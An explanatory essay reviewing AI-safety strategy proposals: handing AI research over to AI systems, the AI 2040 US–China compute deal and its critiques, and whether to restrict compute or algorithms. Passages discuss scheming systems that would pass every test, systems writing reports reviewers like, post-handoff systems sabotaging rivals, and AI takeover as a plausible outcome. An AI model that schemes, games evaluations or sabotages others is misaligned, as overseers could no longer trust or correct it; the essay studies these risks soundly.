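Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, also by Greenblatt, describes what a handoff involves. AI systems take over virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors. They also make the strategic decisions and deal with outside dangers, such as a rival's misaligned AI or a terrorist with a biological weapon. Until a full handoff, the company can use security and oversight meant to work even if its systems are badly misaligned. Afterward, those protections would no longer be enough, and the outcome would depend on whether the systems were trustworthy.

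The handoff can be gradual. For instance, people might let AI systems design experiments on their own but still decide when to train a more capable model. Greenblatt expects such partial handoffs to matter well before a full one. Once the systems have proved reliable, though, he thinks people should complete the handoff, because human work could quickly become too slow to be useful.

To be ready for this, AI systems must not be scheming and must be corrigible, meaning that they accept correction and modification by the people or institution they answer to. Greenblatt wants humans, not AI, to decide how Earth should be governed in the long run and what should become of the rest of the universe.

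Good intentions would not be enough, because nobody can properly check the hardest work after a handoff. One example is judging whether a system's successor, trained by a new method, will remain corrigible once it is far more capable. There may be no experiment that answers this quickly. A system that had learned to write reports that reviewers like could write a persuasive one here without meaning to deceive anybody. A system trusted with this work would have to be honest and competent on questions quite unlike those it was trained on, and recognise when it didn't know the answer. It would also need good judgement about how much effort to put into safety and how much into keeping ahead of rivals.

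The first systems don't have to be perfect at any of this if they can improve on themselves. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. If each generation removed a tenth of the flaws it inherited, about 35% of the original flaws would remain after ten generations. If each generation added a tenth instead, the flaws would grow to about 2.6 times their original level. The two starting points could be hard to tell apart at the handoff.

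Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. If it doesn't exist, people could still hand other tasks to AI systems, but they couldn't leave those systems to manage building ever more capable successors. They would need some other way to end the danger.

Greenblatt recommends handing over to systems only a little above the minimum capability needed. Less capable systems are less likely to scheme, and people can oversee them more easily on any given task. Waiting for much more capable systems would gain little speed, since systems at the level of top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. More capable systems might turn out to be better at the judgement a handoff requires. The company would then have to weigh this benefit against the greater risk of scheming, which he expects to be hard to do well.

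Testing for all this is itself a research problem. In the roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen suggest having experts assess AI work in their own fields and comparing it with good unpublished research. They also suggest leaving certain ideas out of a model's training to see whether it can rediscover them. The company would train its systems on some of the tests and hold back others, from areas it hadn't trained them on, to see whether good behaviour carried over.

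But a scheming system would try to pass all these tests, so a pass means little unless researchers have already dealt with scheming. To study it, they could deliberately create misaligned models and look for methods that correct them. These methods might not work on a system that became a schemer on its own, because it might behave quite differently. This is the weakest part of the plan, and more time would help with it in a way that more AI labour might not, because researchers with several years could wait for real cases of scheming to appear and learn from them.

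Some of the work after a handoff is also close to philosophy, where even human experts can't agree on what counts as a good answer. One *AI 2040* author has conceded that making AI competent at such questions may be very difficult and that the team should have thought about it more carefully. In Plan A, people would have years to make progress on this while working alongside roughly human-level AI, whereas a company in Plan C would have months.

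### Why some lead must remain

After the handoff, the leading company's AI systems are still in a race. A rival one month behind will soon have equally capable systems, and it may not have aligned them. The leader's systems have to keep each generation of successors aligned and also become capable enough in time to prevent a catastrophe caused by someone else. If the company had spent its whole lead on the pause, its systems would have to match the rival's speed from the first day.

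Greenblatt describes the extra work of staying in the basin as a tax on progress, measured by the effort spent keeping a system trustworthy relative to the effort spent making it more capable. By a rough calculation, a one-month lead allows only a small tax. In the original forecast for *AI 2027*, AI goes from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in about nine months. If a careless rival follows that path a month behind, the leader can take ten months and still arrive at the same time, so safety work can add no more than about 11% to the time taken. With a three-month lead, it could add 33%. In a slower takeoff lasting three years, a one-month lead would allow less than 3%.

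Even so, Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks that if the handoff starts well, the systems have a pretty high chance of managing the remaining risks with a lead of about a month. He tentatively puts that chance above 90%. One reason is that at 30 times human pace, each AI researcher could do the equivalent of two and a half years of work in a month, and many copies can work at once. He also expects plentiful AI labour to help safety work more than capability work, so the tax should fall over time.

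The systems could also gain time after the handoff, so the company doesn't have to provide all the time they need beforehand. If they found a way to align more capable AI that took little extra time or resources, they could give it to competitors, who would have little reason to refuse it. If the method demanded much more, careless rivals would refuse it, and the systems would have to stay ahead, persuade governments to require safe methods, or sabotage the rivals' projects. Some versions of this look a lot like a company seizing power with the help of its AI, which many people would consider a disaster even if the AI were perfectly aligned with the company.

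The company needs time both before and after the handoff, so it has to decide how to divide its lead. In the six-month example, a sixth month of pausing would yield another 2.5 units of research but leave the systems with no lead. Greenblatt expects that nobody will know how much lead the systems need, so the company will have to guess. If he is right about the 90%, most of the danger in Plan C comes from starting the handoff badly, so it makes sense to use most of the lead beforehand.

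### The likely result, and other ways out

Greenblatt and Larsen admit that an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, even though the plan is for a responsible company that is already in the lead. The risk could still be below 50%, because there are several kinds of good outcome and a takeover could be more likely than any one of them. They recommend the plan because they think other dangers, including less careful competitors, make it even riskier for the company to stop on its own. They also don't expect the company to become very confident about how large the remaining risk is.

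They expect real companies to do worse. They think a company would probably go past the right stopping point too quickly, then put off a deliberate handoff because its staff wanted to stay involved. The staff would keep approving decisions they could no longer follow, and AI systems would end up in charge anyway, without the tests and preparation of a planned handoff.

If alignment looks too hard for a safe handoff, the company could stop and let its rivals overtake it. It could then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to whoever took the lead. Stopping would also warn governments of the danger, and the warning would be believable because the company had sacrificed its lead. The new leader might ignore the research, though Greenblatt and Larsen note that this is a convenient thing for a company to believe. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to stop,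 but think it quite plausible that stopping will look obviously right in hindsight. Another Redwood Research plan, written for an imaginary developer named Magma, includes a similar choice. Magma moves fast until AI speeds up its research more than about threefold. Then it either automates safety research and continues, joins a long coordinated pause, or destroys itself as a company.

People could also try to keep up with AI instead of handing over to it. The roadmap discusses whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated people could think as fast as AI and might be easier to trust. A very low-confidence estimate is that this might take three to five years with powerful AI and possibly trillions of dollars. Even three years is the upper limit of Plan B's lead and three times the longest lead in Plan C, so only Plan A leaves comfortable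 time for it.

A short lead may therefore do the most good if the company uses part of it to get a longer one. Greenblatt and Larsen treat this as a priority both before and during the pause. For instance, AI systems could design better ways to verify an international agreement and help look for covert projects. Much of this work is easier to check than alignment research, because another team can try to defeat each new method. The company could also show governments what its systems can do and how they go wrong, which might persuade them to slow everyone down. The roadmap's list also includes weapons that would help one country keep its lead. Developing these weapons is much more dangerous, because a misaligned system might take control of them, and a government that felt threatened by them would have less reason to sign an agreement.

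## AI 2040: a US–China deal to reach superintelligence slowly

Greenblatt's Plan A gives developers about ten years, but his ranking doesn't explain how two rival governments would agree to this or stop each other from cheating. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026, tries to explain both. Greenblatt wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead. They tell the story year by year and add more than a dozen supplements on the details. They were still correcting these in late September, according to Timewell (2026), so some numbers may change again.

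The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scenario assumes that the American government makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves realistically, which includes trying to thwart the United States when it has a reason to. The scenario therefore can't be used to estimate how likely such a deal is, and is better suited to testing whether a competent attempt at one could succeed if the other side cheats. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in the scenario's world in 2030.

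### How the deal begins

In the late 2020s, several alarming advances convince the US government that it has lost control of AI development. It doesn't want to slow down alone, because China would carry on and might gain a dangerous advantage. So the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together.

China has two reasons to accept the deal. It shares the American fears about social disruption and loss of control, and enforced parity would improve its position, since the United States has a significant lead in both AI capabilities and compute by 2029.

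In the scenario, the two governments declare what compute they have and stop all new training runs, while existing models keep running. This halt is preparation for a controlled takeoff. After long negotiations, the governments let training resume under joint rules.

Neither government trusts the other, so "AI 2040" proposes a deal designed to leave each side better off even if the other cheats as much as it can. The deal starts with chips, which are much easier to count and inspect than ideas.

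### Finding and watching the chips

New chips are relatively easy to control because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make them. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and each government sends inspectors to check that they comply.

Existing chips take more work to find. Most are in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. The two countries could trace many of the rest through sales records. AI 2040 estimates that they could find 98.5% of all existing chips. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval), assuming that the United States carries out its side competently.

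The owners then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other country's inspectors can check what the chips are doing. *AI 2040* estimates that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. One candidate is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic in a data centre without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the upfront cost of taps inside a data centre at roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the facility's total cost. The basic technology is already on sale, though questions remain about security and about fitting it into real systems.

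Another candidate is a limit on how fast groups of chips can exchange data, since training a large model requires much more data exchange than running one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a minimal version built on real hardware by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. So cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It is much less certain that the equipment would work against a government determined to defeat it.

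### Shared research and a rising ceiling

Inspectors might know where every chip was and still miss a dangerous new training method. AI 2040 therefore proposes "total research transparency", under which AI companies publish their algorithms and nearly all their training code. They put most of their training data in a database that outsiders can examine only with the help of AI systems. They don't publish model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, because a covert project could use stolen or published weights immediately.

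Publication lets people argue about a method while it is still being researched. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, quotes an example from AI 2040 set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, a potentially lucrative method that would let an AI system learn on the job from a small amount of data. But safety cases at the time depend on studying a model before release, which would no longer work if the model could pick up new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the two leaders, who bargain, threaten and yell until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries.

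Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models under these rules. The two governments raise the capability ceiling at the same time and rate. Anyone in the world can use the resulting systems. Other countries join as something between observers and voting members, and in return get access to AI, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

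An equal ceiling removes one reason to leave the deal, because neither country sees the other pull ahead. It also lets weaker companies catch up, since the leaders have published their methods and can't go above the ceiling. AI 2040 holds back new methods because they can't be withdrawn once they are known, so most of the growth in capability comes from additional hardware.

### The threat to destroy compute

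To punish any cheating that inspections reveal, AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would build its new data centres where its rival could most easily attack or seize them. American data centres would go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the host countries would receive payments, jobs and a share of the new economy. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue, and Chinese chips would depend on the United States in the same way.

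If one country breaks the deal, the other destroys or disables the violator's data centres and can expect to lose its own in return. Each side would rather destroy its own chips than let the other capture them. The arrangement also lets the two countries undo some of their progress if AI development goes badly wrong.

### From the deal to superintelligence

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
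|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The two governments make the deal, locate the chips and temporarily halt training |
| 2030 to 2033 | Training resumes under a rising ceiling, and the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year |
| Mid-2030s | Developers pause at top-expert AI and use it for alignment research and much else |
| 2038 to 2039 | Alignment becomes a mature science, and people begin to trust AI systems |
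| 2040 | Humans hand over to AI, and superintelligence follows |

AI 2040 expects that only two months would pass between top-expert AI and superintelligence if AI developed at its default speed. The deal stretches this to about five years, and the pause in the mid-2030s accounts for much of the extra time.

They chose this level because it is close to the highest they think people could control. Their safety case relies on keeping top-expert systems in heavily secured data centres, where people and AI systems from other companies and countries watch what they do. It doesn't assume that the systems are aligned. Companies are no longer racing, so they have no reason to adopt designs whose reasoning humans can't read. The authors don't expect any of this to work on a superintelligence, so development stops before reaching one.

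Researchers first get useful work out of AI systems that may be misaligned, and use it to build systems they can trust to do alignment research honestly. They then run billions of copies of those systems on the rest of the problem. Astral Codex Ten puts the total work at tens of billions of researcher-years. In the best case, researchers replace today's methods with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. Meanwhile, people debate what values AI should have and how far it should obey governments.

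Holding AI at the level of top experts would be hard, because such AI could presumably work out how to build more capable AI. The scenario addresses this partly by requiring publicly released systems to be bad at AI research.

The handoff happens once people are very confident that the AI systems are aligned. AI gets the final say over a few of the most serious decisions, such as whether to use nuclear weapons, so that nobody can launch them in a coup. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. AI 2040 favors the handoff because many of the remaining dangers, including war and a broken treaty, come from people. Superintelligence appears soon afterwards, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and contributed to the scenario, says this is only to keep the story moving. If the AI systems in charge thought they needed until 2100 to be sure of the next step, he would let them take that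 long.

### Why the date is about 2040

Going much faster would leave too little time for alignment and for society to adjust. Astral Codex Ten also gives four reasons not to go much more slowly.

The first is that treaties break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme lasted barely two years. If the AI deal collapsed before the parties had used the time it gave them, the race would start again.

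Covert projects are another reason. AI 2040 calculates that if China hid 1.5% of existing compute and used it to develop AI for military purposes, it would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

Hardware and methods also keep improving, so a system that needs a city-sized data centre today might eventually need only a university department's computers. Inspectors couldn't find every cluster that small without powers that would look authoritarian.

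Finally, the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, builds up during any delay. Alexander thinks this risk alone would allow a somewhat longer delay than the other considerations would, but still decades rather than centuries.

These reasons support different dates. A deal that began in 2030 would hold until about 2060 if it lasted as long as the START treaties, but would be over by 2032 if it lasted as long as the Iran agreement, so the record of treaties is compatible with almost any schedule. The date of around 2040 comes mainly from the estimate for covert projects. That estimate depends on keeping advanced models out of the wrong hands, because a covert project that stole a top-expert system would need less than a decade.

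### If alignment is still unsolved

The authors asked Alexander to stress that the schedule for handing over control in 2040 is provisional, and that they would recommend going more slowly if the balance of risks in the 2030s favoured it. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, developers would remain at top-expert AI and keep working. At one point Alexander says this stage would take about ten years, which would extend it into the mid-2040s.

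Waiting becomes more dangerous over time, though, for the same reasons AI 2040 gives for choosing 2040. By then governments might have to choose between relying on AI systems they don't quite trust and staying in a deal that is falling apart. A company with a six-month lead faces the same choice much sooner, but the governments would face it with far more powerful systems already running. Officials would be under the most pressure to accept a weak safety case when a mistake would do the most harm.

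Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a well-run version of the plan would probably prevent a loss of control, but they don't claim that the extra years will certainly be enough. *AI 2040*, the announcement on AI Futures Project's site, is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of", and one author has said that a shutdown might be even better.

The last steps look rushed even if the research succeeds. A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts pointed out that people start to trust AI in 2039 and hand over the world in 2040. Even if experts were confident by then, most citizens would have had no time to understand the decision, let alone consent to it. The consultant recommended removing every date after the deal takes effect, because the pace should depend on research results and how people vote, which nobody can predict. "AI 2040" keeps the dates, and a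 reader who knows only its title may conclude that it recommends letting AI take control by 2040 whether or not the AI is ready.

### Fast growth and few jobs

The transition would still feel fast under this plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the debate, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss the plan will never read it. He lists five points they will discuss instead, including that everything still happens very fast.

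In the scenario, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. AI can soon do most white-collar work, and by the middle of the decade only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The US government pays everyone a "citizen's dividend" linked to compute production. It starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

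Growth on this scale could wreck the deal. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would increase about ninefold in ten years (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3). China might then fear American factories as much as American AI. The countries therefore confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all of them monitor, and they limit the production of robots, partly through permits that companies can trade.

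Séb Krier, who works at an AI company, doesn't believe that output will grow by 50% in 2032. He argues that *AI 2040* moves much too quickly from AI that can perform a task to reliable, legal robots that organisations know how to use. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project points to its detailed economic modelling and complains that Krier didn't engage with it. One author adds that explosive growth follows fairly directly once AI and robots can produce more chips and robots without human workers.

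Public support for the deal may depend on this forecast, though control of AI doesn't. In the scenario, the dividend makes mass unemployment bearable. If jobs disappeared several years before the new wealth arrived, governments would have much less money while trying to maintain an unpopular deal.

### Who settles disagreements

The 2031 dispute over continual learning ends well because Xi gives way. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal contains no procedure for settling such disputes. In the scenario, the countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, weighting each country's opinion by its bargaining power. The critic contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose dispute system is meant to produce different outcomes than bargaining power alone would. Before giving a rival the means to cripple its economy, a government would want to know what steps come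 between a disagreement and the destruction of its data centres.

An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and invited the critic to propose something better. He argued that transparency and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation even if countries had to improvise a response to each dispute. That may be true once the deal exists, but he barely addressed the critic's other point, that the missing procedure makes governments less likely to sign. Such a procedure would also be hard to design, because two voting members have no tiebreaker and neither superpower would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

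### Weak safety cases and deferential regulators

Even with a good procedure, the people who use it might approve something dangerous. AI 2040 treats a harmful design that gets past every safeguard as the most worrying failure. The continual learning example shows how this could happen, since one country's regulators were ready to accept a method that undermined the existing safety tests. If both countries' regulators had wanted the economic benefits, nobody in the story would have insisted on dealing with the problem.

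AI 2040 relies on transparency here. Regulators must decide in view of outside researchers and foreign governments, who have the same evidence and can object. One supplement suggests that courts might step in when a regulator does a bad job. But outsiders may not have what they need to find the fault. A reader who works through such audits in some detail said that, for today's systems, the weights would be more useful than the training code and data. An author had the opposite intuition, though he conceded that the original reply had overstated how much of the training data outsiders could fully examine.

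Companies may also have too much influence over the regulators. AI 2040 predicts that the leading AI companies will oppose the deal and persuade themselves that some more profitable course is better for humanity. Another reader doubted that total transparency would survive, because the companies already have strong influence over governments and could use it to obstruct or dodge the rules. The author replied that the plan could work with weaker transparency. Weaker transparency makes the deal easier to pass, but it removes part of the defence against regulators who defer to the companies they oversee.

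### Power over people

Krier's main political worry is state power. The deal requires governments to monitor data centres and gives them the means to shut most of these down. He argues that the deal's checks are meant to catch countries that break the agreement and do little to stop a government from abusing the same powers at home.

The AI Futures Project replies that the US government can already see into data centres, take control of companies under the Defense Production Act and use export controls to block the release of a model. The deal would let the public and other countries see much of what that government sees, and would bring more companies and countries to the frontier of AI development. The reply is right that power could become very concentrated without a deal, but its point about existing powers is less convincing. As one reader pointed out, a government that tries to use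 them now does itself serious political damage and may lose in court. Under the deal, the systems for monitoring and controlling AI development would already be operating.

Privacy is a more specific problem. A government can learn a great deal from what people ask an AI system, especially if they use AI to run their businesses and plan their political campaigns. It learns very little about anybody from knowing where a chip is. People also objected that chip tracking would create a "global panopticon", a charge Alexander rejects in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

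The scenario allows some AI services that keep no record of their users' requests. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the worldwide compute limit for these fully private services at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Partially private services could use the equivalent of 100 million, and services without this protection could use 100 billion. If all three reached their limits, the fully private services would use about one millionth of the total compute.

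An author answered that the plan would still work reasonably well if a much larger share of AI use were private. Another commenter thought the problem was deeper, because for any version of the deal that protects the public, the two governments could choose a nearly identical version that doesn't. Each government can punish the other for secretly training a dangerous model, but citizens have no comparable way to punish either government for breaking a promise about privacy.

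### Whether either government would sign

"AI 2040" assumes good American leadership, which is the least realistic part of the scenario. One of its authors has said that the deal probably won't happen, because it depends on the US government deciding to change course. Later in the scenario, politics improves partly because voters and politicians come to rely on trustworthy AI forecasters that can show them where each policy would lead. These forecasters can't help much with the initial decision to make the deal.

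China might not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and says it may not grow. China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and it sees itself as a rising power. It would accept such intrusive inspections only if it believed that an American lead of some months could become permanent domination. The author who replied agreed that the argument for China's participation would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see the danger. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does.

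For both countries to sign, then, the side that is ahead must fear misaligned AI enough to give up its lead, and the side that is behind must expect to lose. The consultant suggested that leaders may instead slow down to protect their own positions, because AI will disrupt domestic politics in both countries well before superintelligence. An agreement that grew out of existing national laws would be sturdier than one that two leaders imposed from above. It would still need inspections at some point, unless each country was willing to trust the other to hold back.

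### What happens if the deal breaks down

In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, Tom Davidson makes the most detailed criticism of the scenario, although he is sympathetic to the plan overall. His main concern is the hardware overhang, which he compares to dry wood piled up while people try to control a fire. The extra chips help with safety research only as long as the deal lasts.

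The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Davidson applies this rule to the growth of compute in the scenario.

| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 5² = 25 times | About two weeks |
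| 2040 | 10,000 times | 5⁴ = 625 times | About 14 hours |

The last figure is hard to believe, because some experiments take a fixed amount of time however many chips there are. But an intelligence explosion that took a month would still be too fast for governments to manage. A country that broke the deal could also use every method the parties had banned, since the companies would have published them. If a government thinks its rival could win in a few weeks, it may cheat first.

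The threat to destroy compute is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson sees three ways it could fail. The other side might take days to notice the violation, or it might notice in time but be unable to destroy the data centres quickly. He worries most that it would choose not to destroy them.

If the United States broke the deal and China carried out its threat to destroy American data centres, China could expect to lose its own too. It would also have to destroy the chip factories and robots, because otherwise the United States could soon rebuild. This would destroy most of both economies, and might even weaken China's position in the race that followed. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040. But both countries also keep some chips in storage, in proportion to what they owned before the deal, and if only those survived, China would have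 a tenth as much compute as the United States.

Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. The same fear would discourage China from destroying American data centres, even after the United States had cheated. The evidence would also be less clear than in a nuclear attack. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* notes that experts might disagree about whether a dangerous takeoff had begun.

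Davidson suggests that governments could let highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but governments would have to trust AI with an enormous weapon before they had solved alignment, and a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Larsen thinks building so many data centres makes sense only if rapid scaling brings large benefits and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Davidson gives good reasons to doubt that the threat would be reliable.

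How much the chance of a breakdown matters depends on the danger without a deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of an AI takeover is 5% if the deal holds and 80% if it breaks down. If the risk without a deal is 50%, the deal is worth making as long as its chance of breaking down is below 60%. If the risk without a deal is only 10%, that chance has to be below about 7%. People who expect a fast and dangerous takeoff without a deal should therefore accept a fragile deal that people who expect less danger should refuse.

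The deal also gives China access to American methods and lets it nearly catch up in compute. If the deal broke down and the race resumed without anyone carrying out the threat, China would be much better placed to win than it is today, and Davidson fears that this could end in a global dictatorship. He doesn't consider this decisive, because he thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by more than it increases the risk of Chinese domination. To avoid the build-up of chips, he leans towards freezing hardware and letting methods improve slowly, at least at first. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but it would be very hard for them to get rid of chips their economies had come to depend on.

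## Which inputs to restrict: compute or algorithms

Davidson would freeze hardware and let algorithms improve slowly, while *AI 2040* does roughly the opposite. Either plan fails if the less restricted input can make up for the other, so the choice depends on how well each can substitute for the other.

### How compute and algorithms combine

Researchers usually multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. A freeze on chips would stop growth in compute but only slow algorithmic progress. It would slow that progress because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips.

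Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled this link. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. F converts effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation gives the speed at which methods improve. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster.

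If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so methods improve almost as fast as experimental compute grows. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, from which they infer that F is a power law, in which each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

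With these values, doubling training compute alone lengthens the time horizon by about 37%. Doubling experimental compute as well, and waiting for methods to catch up, lengthens it by about 85%.

### The test and the projected delays

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes that differ in compute but not in method. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. This rose to 95% after they corrected for Meta's use of the same training text for every size of Llama, which is an inefficient use of compute.

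The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but the evidence is limited. It comes from only two model families, Llama and Qwen. The team measured Llama less carefully than METR usually would and inferred Qwen's time horizons from other tests. The lines also flatten a little at the top. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

They also used the slope to estimate algorithmic progress. They calculated how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed time horizons, then subtracted the growth in training compute. This leaves an improvement in methods of about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% interval is very wide, from roughly twofold to 37-fold.

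The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the data is real, the delays are longer, and the milestone for week-long tasks slips by seven years instead of two.

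In this forecast, compute keeps growing, but more slowly. An agreement could go much further and freeze it. Under the model, methods would then keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β is 1, for example, a fixed stock of chips adds the same absolute amount of efficiency each year. With growth starting at the 3.5-fold annual rate, that amount is about 1.3 times the initial efficiency. After ten years, methods would be about 14 times as efficient, compared with roughly 300,000 times if the 3.5-fold growth had continued.

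### Where the model could break

The model treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", the self-sustaining loop of AI progress on existing chips that a controlled takeoff is mainly meant to prevent.

Including human researchers in the calculation changes the estimate only slightly. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and with that included, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the same calculation gives labour two-thirds of the weight in research. If AI systems tripled the effective amount of research labour every year while compute stayed fixed, methods would still improve about twofold a year by the same formula.

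Compute limits would slow progress most reliably before AI does much of the research. They could still help afterwards, because AIs doing research also run on chips. But inspectors would then have to limit what the chips were used for as well as how many there were.

Whitfill and colleagues used a time horizon that doubled every seven months, but estimates from 2026 are shorter. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later gave roughly four months. If the doubling time were four months and nothing else changed, Whitfill and colleagues' method would put algorithmic progress at about 25-fold a year. This is still inside their interval but hard to believe, so another input has probably changed as well. Compute may have grown faster than they assumed, or each unit of compute may now produce a larger gain.

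The use of compute is changing too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a 2026 finding that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Whitfill and colleagues excluded the compute for running finished models from their totals. That was reasonable while people did the research, but it becomes less reasonable as companies use more AI agents to write their research code.

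### Cheap to discover, expensive to use

A historical study suggests that compute limits would have much less effect than the model predicts. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. Limiting every researcher to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the total compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

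His figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that a method still works in large models. But researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If these trends continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow research, though it would be far below what companies use to train their leading models.

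However, counting innovations gives each one equal weight, and most of the historical gain came from very few. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by taking a small modern model and removing its improvements one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold at small scale.

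Most of the remainder seems to come from methods that help more as compute grows. The main one is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to larger models, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Their own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models could be well off. The more usual assumption is that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this assumption to estimate algorithmic progress, but also describes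 how the gains could grow with the compute budget.

The Transformer shows how both studies can be right. Barnett estimates that its inventors used eight older chips with about 1% of the computing power of eight H100s. No plausible cap on compute would have prevented the discovery, but a developer restricted to small models would have gained far less from it. A limit on compute may therefore do little to stop people from finding new methods but still reduce how much developers gain from them.

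Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which capability eventually stagnates once compute stops growing, however good the methods become. One reason they give not to rely on it is that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If governments froze compute, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work well on little hardware, and nobody knows how many exist.

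### Growing compute or growing algorithms

In *AI 2040*, compute grows while regulators hold back new methods. They steer research towards advances that don't spread easily, such as huge libraries of training tasks or methods that work only at large scale.

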